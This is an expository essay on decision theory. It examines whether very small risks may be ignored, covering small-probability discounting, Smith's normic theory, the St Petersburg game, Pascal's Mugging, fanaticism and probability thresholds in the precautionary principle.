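Adler's perfectly rational official would never need a cutoff, and the standard theory of rational choice supports Adler. Under expected utility theory, a rational person chooses the action A with the highest value of

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O),

where the sum covers every possible outcome O, Pr(O | A) is the probability of O if the person does A, and u(O) is the utility of O. An outcome drops out of the sum only if its probability or its utility is exactly zero. However improbable an outcome is, it can decide the matter if it is bad enough.

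Suppose a cook who goes to the shops for a missing ingredient has a 90% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 10 and a wasted trip is worth −2, so without the risk of an accident, the trip has an expected value of 8.8. But if the cook rates a death at −1 billion, a 1 in 23 million chance of killing someone subtracts about 43, and the cook should stay at home.

Smith thinks it can be rational to ignore a very small risk, even for someone with unlimited time to calculate. Some people believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. The obvious way to express this in decision theory is to give a death infinite disutility. But then any chance of death, including the small chance of a fatal car crash, is an infinite expected loss, so these people could never justify driving to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend. Smith also wants to avoid having to yield to a stranger's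 far-fetched threats, a problem known as Pascal's Mugging.

### Deleting improbable outcomes

The simplest amendment is to choose a threshold t, delete every outcome with a probability below t, and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The value of an action is then

EU_t(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O) ÷ Σ Pr(O | A),

where both sums cover only the outcomes with a probability of at least t. Philosophers call this small-probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. If t is one in a million, the fatal crash drops out and the cook can go to the shops.

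The result depends on how the person describes the outcomes. Smith imagines a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, in an area where 1 in 10,000 houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. The owner ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If the owner lists "blue asbestos dust" and "brown asbestos dust" separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the owner ignores both and may drill. If the owner lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000, so the owner must consider it.

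The problem gets worse when outcomes are described in more detail. The owner could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact mixture of plaster, wood and concrete in the dust, each with a probability below the threshold. Every outcome would then be ignored, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Ordinary expected utility doesn't have this problem, because splitting an outcome leaves the total unchanged.

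Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers treating outcomes as different only if the decision-maker prefers one to the other. This would solve the asbestos case, since nobody cares which colour of asbestos they inhale, but not a case in Barrington (2022), *Deontological decision theory*. Two military commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and the threshold for ignoring a risk is 0.3%. The first commander's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians. The second's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. The expected number of deaths is 0.4 in both cases, but the second commander may ignore the danger because it consists of two different outcomes, each with a probability of 0.2%.

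If a missile had a 50% chance of going astray and was equally likely to hit any of 200 buildings, each with a different number of people inside, each outcome would have a probability of only 0.25%. With enough buildings, a commander who ignored outcomes below a certain probability could ignore almost any danger.

One reply is to lower the threshold when the outcomes are more finely divided. Barrington answers with a third commander, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, so the test is allowed. Now suppose a successful test also wins one of 1,000 prizes. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.1%, and the threshold has to fall below that to keep the successes in the calculation. But then the risk to civilians counts as well, so adding the prize may turn a permitted test into a forbidden one.

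### The death lottery

Smith's second objection is about a deliberate gamble with somebody's life. An official puts one marked ticket in a barrel with a very large number of blanks and draws a ticket at random. If it is the marked one, an innocent person dies. With enough blanks, the probability of death falls below any threshold, so the amended theory allows the official to ignore it.

Most people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, but would not hold a lottery that might kill someone to get them, however many tickets it had. With 100 million tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than a four-mile drive. A decision theory amended to ignore risks below one in a million would disregard both possible deaths, so it would favour the lottery if the painkillers were slightly cheaper that way.

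Ordinary expected utility theory favours the lottery too, so this is not a reason to go back to it. A defender of expected utility could say that killing someone by lottery is worse than killing them by accident, and give it a lower utility. That would explain why the lottery needs more tickets than the drive would suggest, but not why it is wrong however many tickets it has. The lower utility would not help the amended theory, because that theory deletes improbable outcomes however bad they are.

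### Two tins of paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that a rule of this kind can treat a worse option as equal to a better one. A risk analyst has to rank two paints for a playground purely by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that paint B can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In state 3 of the table, such a child comes to the playground. The numbers only rank the results, and higher is better:

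| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paint A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Paint A is better than paint B in state 3 and equally good in every other state, so A statewise dominates B. But if state 3 is improbable enough to ignore, the analyst has to call the paints equally good. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no good rule for handling risk would allow this. Ignoring improbable states would also let a regulator reject a safety measure that cost nothing.

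The example shows only that the rule produces a tie where there should be a winner. An obvious repair is to add a tie-breaker.

### Kosonen's repairs

Kosonen examines whether any of several versions of discounting avoids these problems. The simple rule is *naive discounting*. *Lexical discounting* adds the tie-breaker of choosing the option with the higher ordinary expected utility when two options are equal after the deletions. This picks the right paint, but it can go wrong in another way.

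Suppose a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, the threshold is 3%, and utility is simply money:

| | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $90 more if the number is 50. Lexical discounting ignores the $100 prize in both options, because its probability is 1% in A and 2% in B. A then has a 50 in 99 chance of paying $10, worth $5.05, and B has a 49 in 98 chance, worth $5.00. Because these values are not tied, the rule does not use the $100 prize as a tie-breaker, and it selects A, the worse option.

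*State discounting* deletes improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. The numbers 50 and 51 then drop out for both options, which are left equal, and the tie-breaker correctly selects B. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one state. Kosonen considers grouping together the numbers that make no difference to either of the options being compared. With a threshold of 2%, consider three new options:

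- D pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise.
- E pays $10 whatever happens.
- F pays $1,000 on 1, and $1 otherwise.

When the person compares D and E, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so it counts, and D is worth $20 against E's $10. When they compare E and F, the number 1 is a separate state and is ignored, so E is worth $10 against F's $1. When they compare F and D, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and both are ignored, so F is worth $1 and D nothing. The person therefore prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, so they have no best option.

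Comparing all three options at once would remove this cycle and make E the best. But if F were then withdrawn, the person would switch from E to D, even though F was never the option they wanted. One could instead compare each option separately with getting nothing, but then A beats B again.

The most promising version, *tail discounting*, comes from Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It requires the person to rank an option's outcomes from worst to best, remove a probability of t from each end, and rescale what is left. Ordinary expected utility again breaks ties. Here is how it works for options A and B with a threshold of 3%:

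| | A before | A after trimming | B before | B after trimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 49% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| $100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Removing the top 3% of probability from A takes away its 1% chance of $100 and 2 percentage points of its chance of $10. In B, it takes away the 2% chance of $100 and 1 percentage point of the chance of $10. Both options are left with 94% of their original probability, including a 48% chance of $10, so each is worth 0.48 ÷ 0.94 × $10, or about $5.11. B wins the tie-breaker because its ordinary expected value is $6.90, compared with $6.00 for A.

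Tail discounting also handles the asbestos case. Harms from both kinds of dust are at the bad end of the ranking, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. Subtracting 1 in 15,000 leaves 1 in 30,000, so the danger still counts, though at a third of its real probability. The two commanders are also treated almost equally, since each is left with a 0.1% chance of killing about 100 people.

The drawback of tail discounting is that it violates a principle called Independence. If someone prefers X to Y, Independence requires them to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, all else being equal. Kosonen imagines a terrible gamble with a 50% chance of winning $1 and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Anyone would rather have nothing. Now suppose the threshold is 1%, and two packages each give a 98% chance of $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, the safe package gives nothing and the risky package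 gives the terrible gamble.

The risky package has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which tail discounting removes, so the package is worth $1. The safe package is worth about 99 cents. The person therefore prefers the risky package, and would however large the loss was.

A trader could profit from this. Suppose the person owns the risky package and has the right to swap the terrible gamble for nothing if it comes up. They know they would make the swap, so they effectively have the safe package. They would pay half a cent to give up the right to swap. But they could have had the risky package for free by never swapping, so the trader has made half a cent for certain. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

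The person loses half a cent and, worse, has paid to give up the chance to avoid a 50% risk of losing $1 million. They could save the fee by resolving in advance never to swap, but then they would have to go through with the gamble when it came up, which Kosonen finds just as irrational.

### Fanaticism or cycles

The main attraction of discounting small probabilities is that it may avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff beats any certain modest good. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) calls fanaticism extremely counterintuitive. Expected utility theory leads to fanaticism if utility has no upper limit.

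Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounting cannot achieve this without another serious fault. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet nobody should ignore any of them. A raffle with a million tickets and a million different prizes might be an example. A discounter therefore needs a procedure to separate these cases from those where it is right to ignore improbable outcomes. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure either gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences, like those among D, E and F. Cibinel argues that this dilemma also applies to tail discounting and to a threshold that varies with the context.

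One of Kosonen's examples shows how fanaticism can return under tail discounting. Suppose someone already thinks they have a 5% chance of going to heaven. An outcome that good is not confined to the tail that they ignore, so they may have to take seriously even a tiny extra chance of something equally good.

Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about opponents of fanaticism in general. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, they must either accept cyclic preferences or give up some extremely plausible principles. He suggests they could instead hold that neither the long shot nor the certain good has to be better.

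Kosonen notes that expected utility theory also leaves people with unlimited utilities open to money pumps, so violating a principle of rationality doesn't by itself show that discounting is the worse theory. Many regulators can avoid the dilemma, though. An agency setting a limit for a food dye, for example, deals with a limited number of deaths, so ordinary expected utility will not lead it to stake everything on an astronomical payoff. It therefore has little need to discount small risks to avoid fanaticism.

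### Small risks and much smaller ones

Barrington's most practical objection is that discounters cannot tell a small risk from a much smaller one. A doctor ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of a vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical turns the dose bright pink and raises that chance to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below the threshold, so a doctor who follows the simple rule is indifferent between the doses.

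A tie-breaker would lead the doctor to choose the ordinary dose, as long as a death has a finite disutility. But if the pink dose were one cent cheaper, the two options would no longer be tied, and the doctor would have to accept a hundredfold increase in the patient's risk to save a cent.

Placing the threshold between the two risks, say at 1 in 50 million, would rule out the pink dose. Barrington then adds a blue dose with a risk of 1 in a billion. The threshold can favour the blue dose over the ordinary one only if it moves again, to somewhere between their two risks. That makes the ordinary dose too dangerous to give, although it was acceptable before the blue dose was added.

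Discounters, who ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold, can be insensitive to how bad those outcomes are. Barrington imagines a car wired to set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, a discounter is as willing to drive this car as an ordinary car.

Ignoring a possibility can also make people turn down excellent bets. Suppose a flatmate has a 1 in 365 chance of being at home tonight, and the threshold for ignoring a possibility is 1 in 350. A billionaire offers to pay you $1 billion if the flatmate is at home, and you pay one cent if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but someone who treats the probability as zero would refuse it.

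### Ignoring what would need explaining

Smith's own solution is to decide which risks to ignore by how much explanation an outcome would need, rather than by its probability. Smith calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or a traffic jam. But if an opponent at poker is dealt a better hand, that is bad luck and needs no special explanation. The more explanation an outcome would need, the lower its *normic risk*.

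In this theory, a person first sets aside outcomes that are more abnormal than some limit, then weighs the rest by probability in the usual way. Smith measures abnormality in whole numbers, starting from 0 for outcomes that need no special explanation. The key rule is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y),

because explaining either X or Y is enough to explain why one of them happened.

This rule deals with both of Smith's objections to the simple amendment. If asbestos dust is too normal to ignore, at least one of its two types must be too, so the owner cannot justify ignoring the whole danger by splitting it. In the death lottery, some ticket has to be drawn and all the tickets are equally normal, so every ticket has an abnormality of 0 and nobody may ignore the marked one, however many blanks there are. A fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy would need an explanation, such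 as failed brakes, so the driver may ignore it.

The same rule creates a new problem, which Smith acknowledges and leaves open. In one example, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof that will collapse if any one of them fails. Builders have tested them all, so it would be abnormal for any particular support to fail. By Smith's rule, a collapse is no less abnormal than the failure of a single support. But if each support has a 2% chance of failing independently, the chance of a collapse is about 33%, which someone thinking of moving in should not ignore.

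Smith points out that the simple amendment could lead to the same mistake if the failure of each support is listed as a separate outcome. Tail discounting avoids this by counting the bad outcomes together.

Nuclear power may be a real case of this kind. A meltdown at a well-run reactor would need a special explanation, and by Smith's rule a meltdown somewhere among 400 such reactors is no less abnormal, even if one could be expected every 25 years.

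### Three objections and Smith's reply

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three further objections to the theory, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The first uses the playground paint example again. If the child's condition is abnormal enough to ignore, the theory still ranks the two paints equally. Smith says one could accept this, but also offers a tie-breaker based on ordinary expected utility. The tie-breaker works better than it did in lexical discounting, because Smith now removes the same states for every option, so the rule can never select a dominated one. It does not fully answer the objection, since a town that also cared about cost could still choose the dangerous paint to save a cent.

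The second objection is that the theory lets people ignore dangers that are easy to deal with. Diabetes and Addison's disease, for instance, are departures from how the body normally works, but doctors can treat them effectively. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Suppose someone booking a trip wonders whether they have Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. With no symptoms and no known tick bite, they may ignore the possibility. If they find a bite, having the disease would need less explanation, and if they develop a rash, not having the disease would need more. In either case, they might have to take the possibility of Lyme disease into account.

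The third objection is that the most extreme dangers are often the most abnormal, so the theory would let people ignore the ones that matter most. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is a building material that gives off unusually large amounts of radon. Smith replies that a high level is not abnormal in the theory's sense just because the average is known to be low, but that it would be if inspectors had tested the material and found it safe.

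This is a good answer about radon, but Smith accepts the general point and thinks people may sometimes ignore even extreme dangers. In one example, a shopper's route passes some diplomatic buildings. The shopper might crash into an envoy's car, prevent the envoy from reaching urgent peace talks and so cause a nuclear war. Choosing a supermarket on that basis does seem absurd, but the shopper doesn't need a threshold to ignore the risk. The envoy might equally have been about to wreck the talks, so the two possibilities roughly cancel, as with Ord and colleagues' pencil.

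Smith's theory permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but does not require it, and they may always use ordinary expected utility instead. The person thinking of living under the damaged roof may therefore count the risk of collapse. But someone who ignores that risk and moves in also complies with the theory, unless the limit on abnormality is strict enough to make the collapse count. Smith admits that setting a stricter limit just for such cases would look ad hoc.

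## Do probability thresholds answer Pascal's Mugging?

Recent defenders of a probability threshold mostly worry more about offers of enormous rewards than about shopping trips and asbestos. One of the oldest puzzles about such offers is a coin-tossing game.

### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars, which is $2 for the first toss, $4 for the second, $8 for the third and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds the same amount to the expected value:

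½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $4 is only 1 in 4.

Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St. Petersburg game in a 1713 letter, using a die instead of a coin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. An older entry in the encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25 to play. In 1714 Bernoulli suggested that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", in a translation that Beckstead and Thomas quote.

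This gives the game a modest value that depends little on the exact threshold. With Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 prizes count and the game is worth about $13. A limit 200 billion times smaller, 1 in 2 quadrillion, raises its value only to about $50. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, offered people games of different maximum lengths and found support for Bernoulli's conjecture that people neglect very improbable events.

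The mathematicians Gabriel Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, preferred a different solution, arguing that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. If the value of money rises with its square root, a version of the game with prizes half as large is worth only about 2.9 coins. But the organiser can restore the puzzle by raising the prizes. If heads on toss n pays 4^n dollars, the square root is 2^n and the expected value is infinite again.

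Nobody could pay such prizes. A casino with $1 billion could cover the first 29 prizes in full, which makes the original game worth about $31. The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson reply that this doesn't help someone who thinks there is any chance that the offer is genuine, because one trillionth of an infinite expected value is still infinite.

### A stranger's promise

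Pascal's Mugging raises a similar problem without an infinite sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described it in a 2007 blog post, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an eternal reward justifies believing in God. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return.

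Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal decides the chance is a million times smaller, the mugger can make the promise a million times larger. The mugger can always name a large enough number if Pascal's probability isn't zero and doesn't shrink as fast as the promise grows, and if there is no limit to how much happy life is worth. In Yudkowsky's version, the stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it.

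Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like these will very probably end up needlessly "poor and on death's door", and that they should instead treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

Buffon wanted one threshold for everybody. Kosonen explains in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that Monton thinks the threshold can vary from person to person, within reason, and suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. That is about the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row.

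With a threshold this low, people would still wear seat belts and worry about rare side effects. But the threshold gives Pascal little protection. If he thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest, he can ignore the offer. If he thinks the chance is 1 in a quadrillion, he has to consider it, and the mugger only has to promise more. Nobody can estimate the chance that a stranger has magical powers to within a factor of ten. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations suggests that any figure that small is also hard to justify, because Pascal would have to be almost perfectly certain that his reasons for doubting magic were sound. A threshold of one in a billion would be safer against muggers, but it would also exclude more real dangers.

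### The devil's 50,000 trades

Even if Pascal could estimate the probability exactly, he would face a paradox that Beckstead and Thomas describe. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

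| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 13,808 | 10^13,808 | Just over 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks good, but a person who accepts all 50,000 has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call such a person *reckless*, which means almost the same as fanatical. A person who refuses one of the trades is *timid*, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it. The only other alternative is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each deal could then be better than the one before without the last being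 better than the first.

Someone who ignores chances below one in a million has to be timid and refuse the 13,809th trade, which would lower the chance of winning from about 1.0006 in a million to 0.9996 in a million. This person has already accepted 13,808 reductions of the same proportion, each for a tenfold increase in the prize, and this one differs only in crossing the threshold. With Monton's threshold, the refusal comes at the 35,215th trade.

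The threshold doesn't even prevent much recklessness. By the time this person refuses a trade, they have given up a certain year of life for a chance of just over one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a long shot slightly above any threshold is hardly less objectionable than one slightly below it. They suggest that a vague threshold, like Peterson's, might ease the problem. No single trade would then clearly be the first to refuse, but the dying person would still have to stop somewhere.

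Timidity also causes problems in less fantastic cases. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of activating, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer can modify it so that, when activated, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This is almost certainly much better, and at worst it saves one fewer life. The engineer then makes 999 more changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. The machine now has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change seemed to be an improvement, but for some numbers like these, a timid person must deny that the final machine is better than the original.

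### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. One problem with rejecting it is that people's decisions would depend on remote events they can't affect. For example, if there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, the value of helping people today depends on how close past lives have already brought it to that limit. A donor might then have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. According to a summary of the paper, this objection assumes that a world is better the more total value it contains.

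A related argument appears in Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, and works with small numbers. Someone on Earth can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet, which nobody here can affect, has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from 1 to 10. The long shot on Earth pays off exactly when the planet is empty. Here are the chances of each total for the two places together:

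| Total happy lives | Certain option | Long shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The long shot just moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. It is at least as likely as the certain option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some, so it *stochastically dominates* the certain option. If the distant planet should make no difference to the choice, the long shot must also be better for Earth alone. With a million possible numbers of lives on the planet instead of ten, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is, by the same reasoning, better than one life for certain.

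The example relies on the long shot paying off when the planet is empty. Someone who wants to avoid an almost lifeless universe could see that as a good reason to choose the long shot only in this case. Kosonen adds that the two principles behind the argument contradict each other once they cover games with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg game. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended the Egyptology argument against recent objections.

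### What a fanatic has to accept

A fanatic could give up utility for nothing in the St Petersburg game. Suppose its prizes are in units of utility and the fanatic has just won 1,024 units. A new game has infinite expected utility, so the fanatic would give up a unit to swap the prize for another game. They would do the same whatever they had won, so they know before the first toss that they will give up a unit to exchange one game for another exactly like it. Beckstead and Thomas show that the underlying problem does not depend on expected utility theory. Any reckless person can face a game that they consider better than every prize it could give.

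Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than a guaranteed ten billion happy years, the same chance of living forever must be better too. A reckless person would therefore give up the ten billion years for any chance of eternal life, however small.

Fanatical reasoning is also unstable. Suppose Pascal imagines a second magician, who punishes people for paying muggers by taking away 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If the mugger's chance of being honest is 1 in 10 quadrillion, paying has an expected gain of 10 days if the second magician's chance of existing is 10% lower than that, and an expected loss of 10 days if it is 10% higher. Ord and colleagues could treat the risks of holding and dropping a pencil as equal, but a fanatic would need them to be almost exactly equal, because the stakes magnify any difference. In *Planning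 for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

Some gambles have no well-defined expected value. In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in the order of the tosses gives 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, or about 0.69. Adding the same terms in a different order can give about 0.35, or any other number. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the value of humanity's future may have a probability distribution with the same problem. If so, people who rank options by expected total value alone could never say that one real option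 is better than another.

Barrett argues that fanatics also face the more general difficulties that critics raise against moderate views, and exposure to money pumps seems to be one of them.

### Other ways to refuse the mugger

Pascal could refuse without ignoring any probability if there were a limit to how good an outcome could be. If nothing could be worth more than a million good lives, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of the best possible outcome would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a life, or about a quarter of a second. Pascal would keep his wallet, and the dying person would stop trading with the devil once the ticket's value was close to the maximum. Ten billion happy years may well be close to that point.

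A limit on how good outcomes can be gives a better reason to stop than a probability threshold does, but it has odd results of its own. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the value of 10 billion happy years is already close enough to the limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years. A limit on good outcomes also doesn't help with Yudkowsky's version of the mugging, in which the mugger makes a threat. To ignore the threat, one would have to say that suffering eventually stops getting much worse as more people suffer, which is harder to believe.

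A limit on value can even encourage long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its past was secretly terrible. If the accepted history is true, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past really was terrible.

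Another option is to treat larger promises as less believable. If the chance that the mugger can deliver N happy lives is never more than 1 in N, the expected gain is never more than one life. But the probability has to fall at least this fast. If it fell only with the square root of N, a promise of 10^20 lives would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true, for an expected gain of 10 billion lives.

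The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the faster fall. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one in N of the people involved is in that position, so anyone should start out doubting that they are. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the extra days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky later pointed out that starting with such a low probability could make people too stubborn. If Pascal began at 1 in 10^100, he might have to keep doubting the mugger even after watching him move the Moon, because a hallucination would still be far more likely.

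In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) favours a middle position that makes some gambles optional, and Tarsney's work on background uncertainty suggests which ones. Nobody knows how much good and bad the universe already contains, counting past people, animals and perhaps life elsewhere. When this uncertainty is large enough, an option with a higher expected value can stochastically dominate its rival. This also happens in the example of the distant planet, but there the long shot has to pay off when the planet is empty, which isn't required here. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance must then choose the option with the higher expected value.

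Roughly, a certain gain of s lives raises the chance of passing any given total by at most s divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. A probability p of an astronomical gain raises that chance by about p, except at the extremes. The long shot is therefore compulsory, under suitable assumptions, if

p > s ÷ spread,

and optional if p is well below that. If the spread is a billion lives and the money in the wallet could otherwise do as much good as a thousandth of a life, the cut-off is 1 in a trillion. A mugger with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering an astronomical number of lives falls well below it, so Pascal may refuse.

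This cut-off is less arbitrary than Monton's because it follows from the stakes and from what people don't know. But if the spread were 10^20 lives, the cut-off would be 1 in 10^23 and Pascal would have to pay. Whether he may keep his wallet would then depend on how uncertain he is about distant aliens, and Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt is much the same. And "optional" means that Pascal could also rationally hand over the wallet.

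### Ordinary risks and small contributions

A threshold lets Pascal keep his wallet if he is confident that the chance that the mugger is honest falls below it. But it doesn't justify ignoring a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, which is ten times Buffon's limit and 2 trillion times Monton's. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million.

An argument isn't a Pascal's Mugging just because the stakes are large; the probability must also be tiny. Kosonen makes this point in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at 1 in 30. Anyone who dismisses a concern as Pascalian, as some critics do with AI catastrophe, therefore has to show that its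 probability is tiny.

One-in-a-million chances are harder to judge. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare acting on them to wearing a seat belt, which nobody thinks is fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but denies that the comparison justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

A threshold is also hard to apply when the risk is large but one person can reduce it only slightly. Tarsney gives the example of voting, where a candidate might have a 50% chance of winning and one more vote might raise that chance by one in ten million. Both results are far too likely to ignore, so the voter must still weigh that small increase if the threshold applies to outcomes. If it applies instead to the difference one person makes, the voter can ignore the increase, but so can every other voter.

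Kosonen's example is an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose ten million people can each launch a cheap rocket with a 1 in 2 million chance of stopping it. If they all launch, and the rockets succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. They could avoid this by applying the threshold to the group's combined chance of success, but then people could no longer use the threshold to justify staying out of a large effort just because their own chance of making a difference was small.

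## How remote must a danger be before precaution no longer applies?

According to the precautionary principle, people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes both this declaration and the Wingspread Statement, which omits the condition about cost. Neither text specifies how likely a threat must be for the principle to apply.

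If the mere possibility of a catastrophe were enough to require precaution, the precautionary principle would forbid almost everything, including its own recommendations. Suppose a government is considering solar geoengineering, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Someone can imagine the particles setting off a reaction that kills all life, so the principle would forbid spraying. But someone can also imagine that without the cooling, melting ice will release a deadly microbe, so the principle would require spraying. The philosopher Neil Manson compares this with a well-known objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might exist and punish people for believing in Pascal's.

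The problem also arises in more realistic cases. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* examines a version of the principle that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Suppose a government counts 1,000 extra patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. All its health advisers agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to 999 at most, and the government is about to accept that risk for the economic gain. Then a fringe expert with little credibility predicts 1,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain can now justify avoiding the lockdown. A lower limit on probability would let the government disregard his prediction, but it would not explain why one more patient should matter so much.

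Most defenders of precaution therefore accept some lower limit. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, think it would be absurd to take precautions against a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer, the figure for the orange dye that the FDA tried to exempt.

### Three kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a minimum probability. Peterson's formulation of the principle, which Boyer-Kassem discusses, applies only to disasters that are "not negligibly unlikely".

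Other philosophers ask whether a danger is plausible, without setting a probability threshold. Stephen Gardiner requires the feared outcome to be realistic, and Daniel Steel discusses a version that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. Germany's Constitutional Court applied a similar test when it rejected the complaint about the Large Hadron Collider because the woman who filed it could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen.

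The limit can also fall as the possible harm gets worse, as the German judges required for reactors in the Kalkar case.

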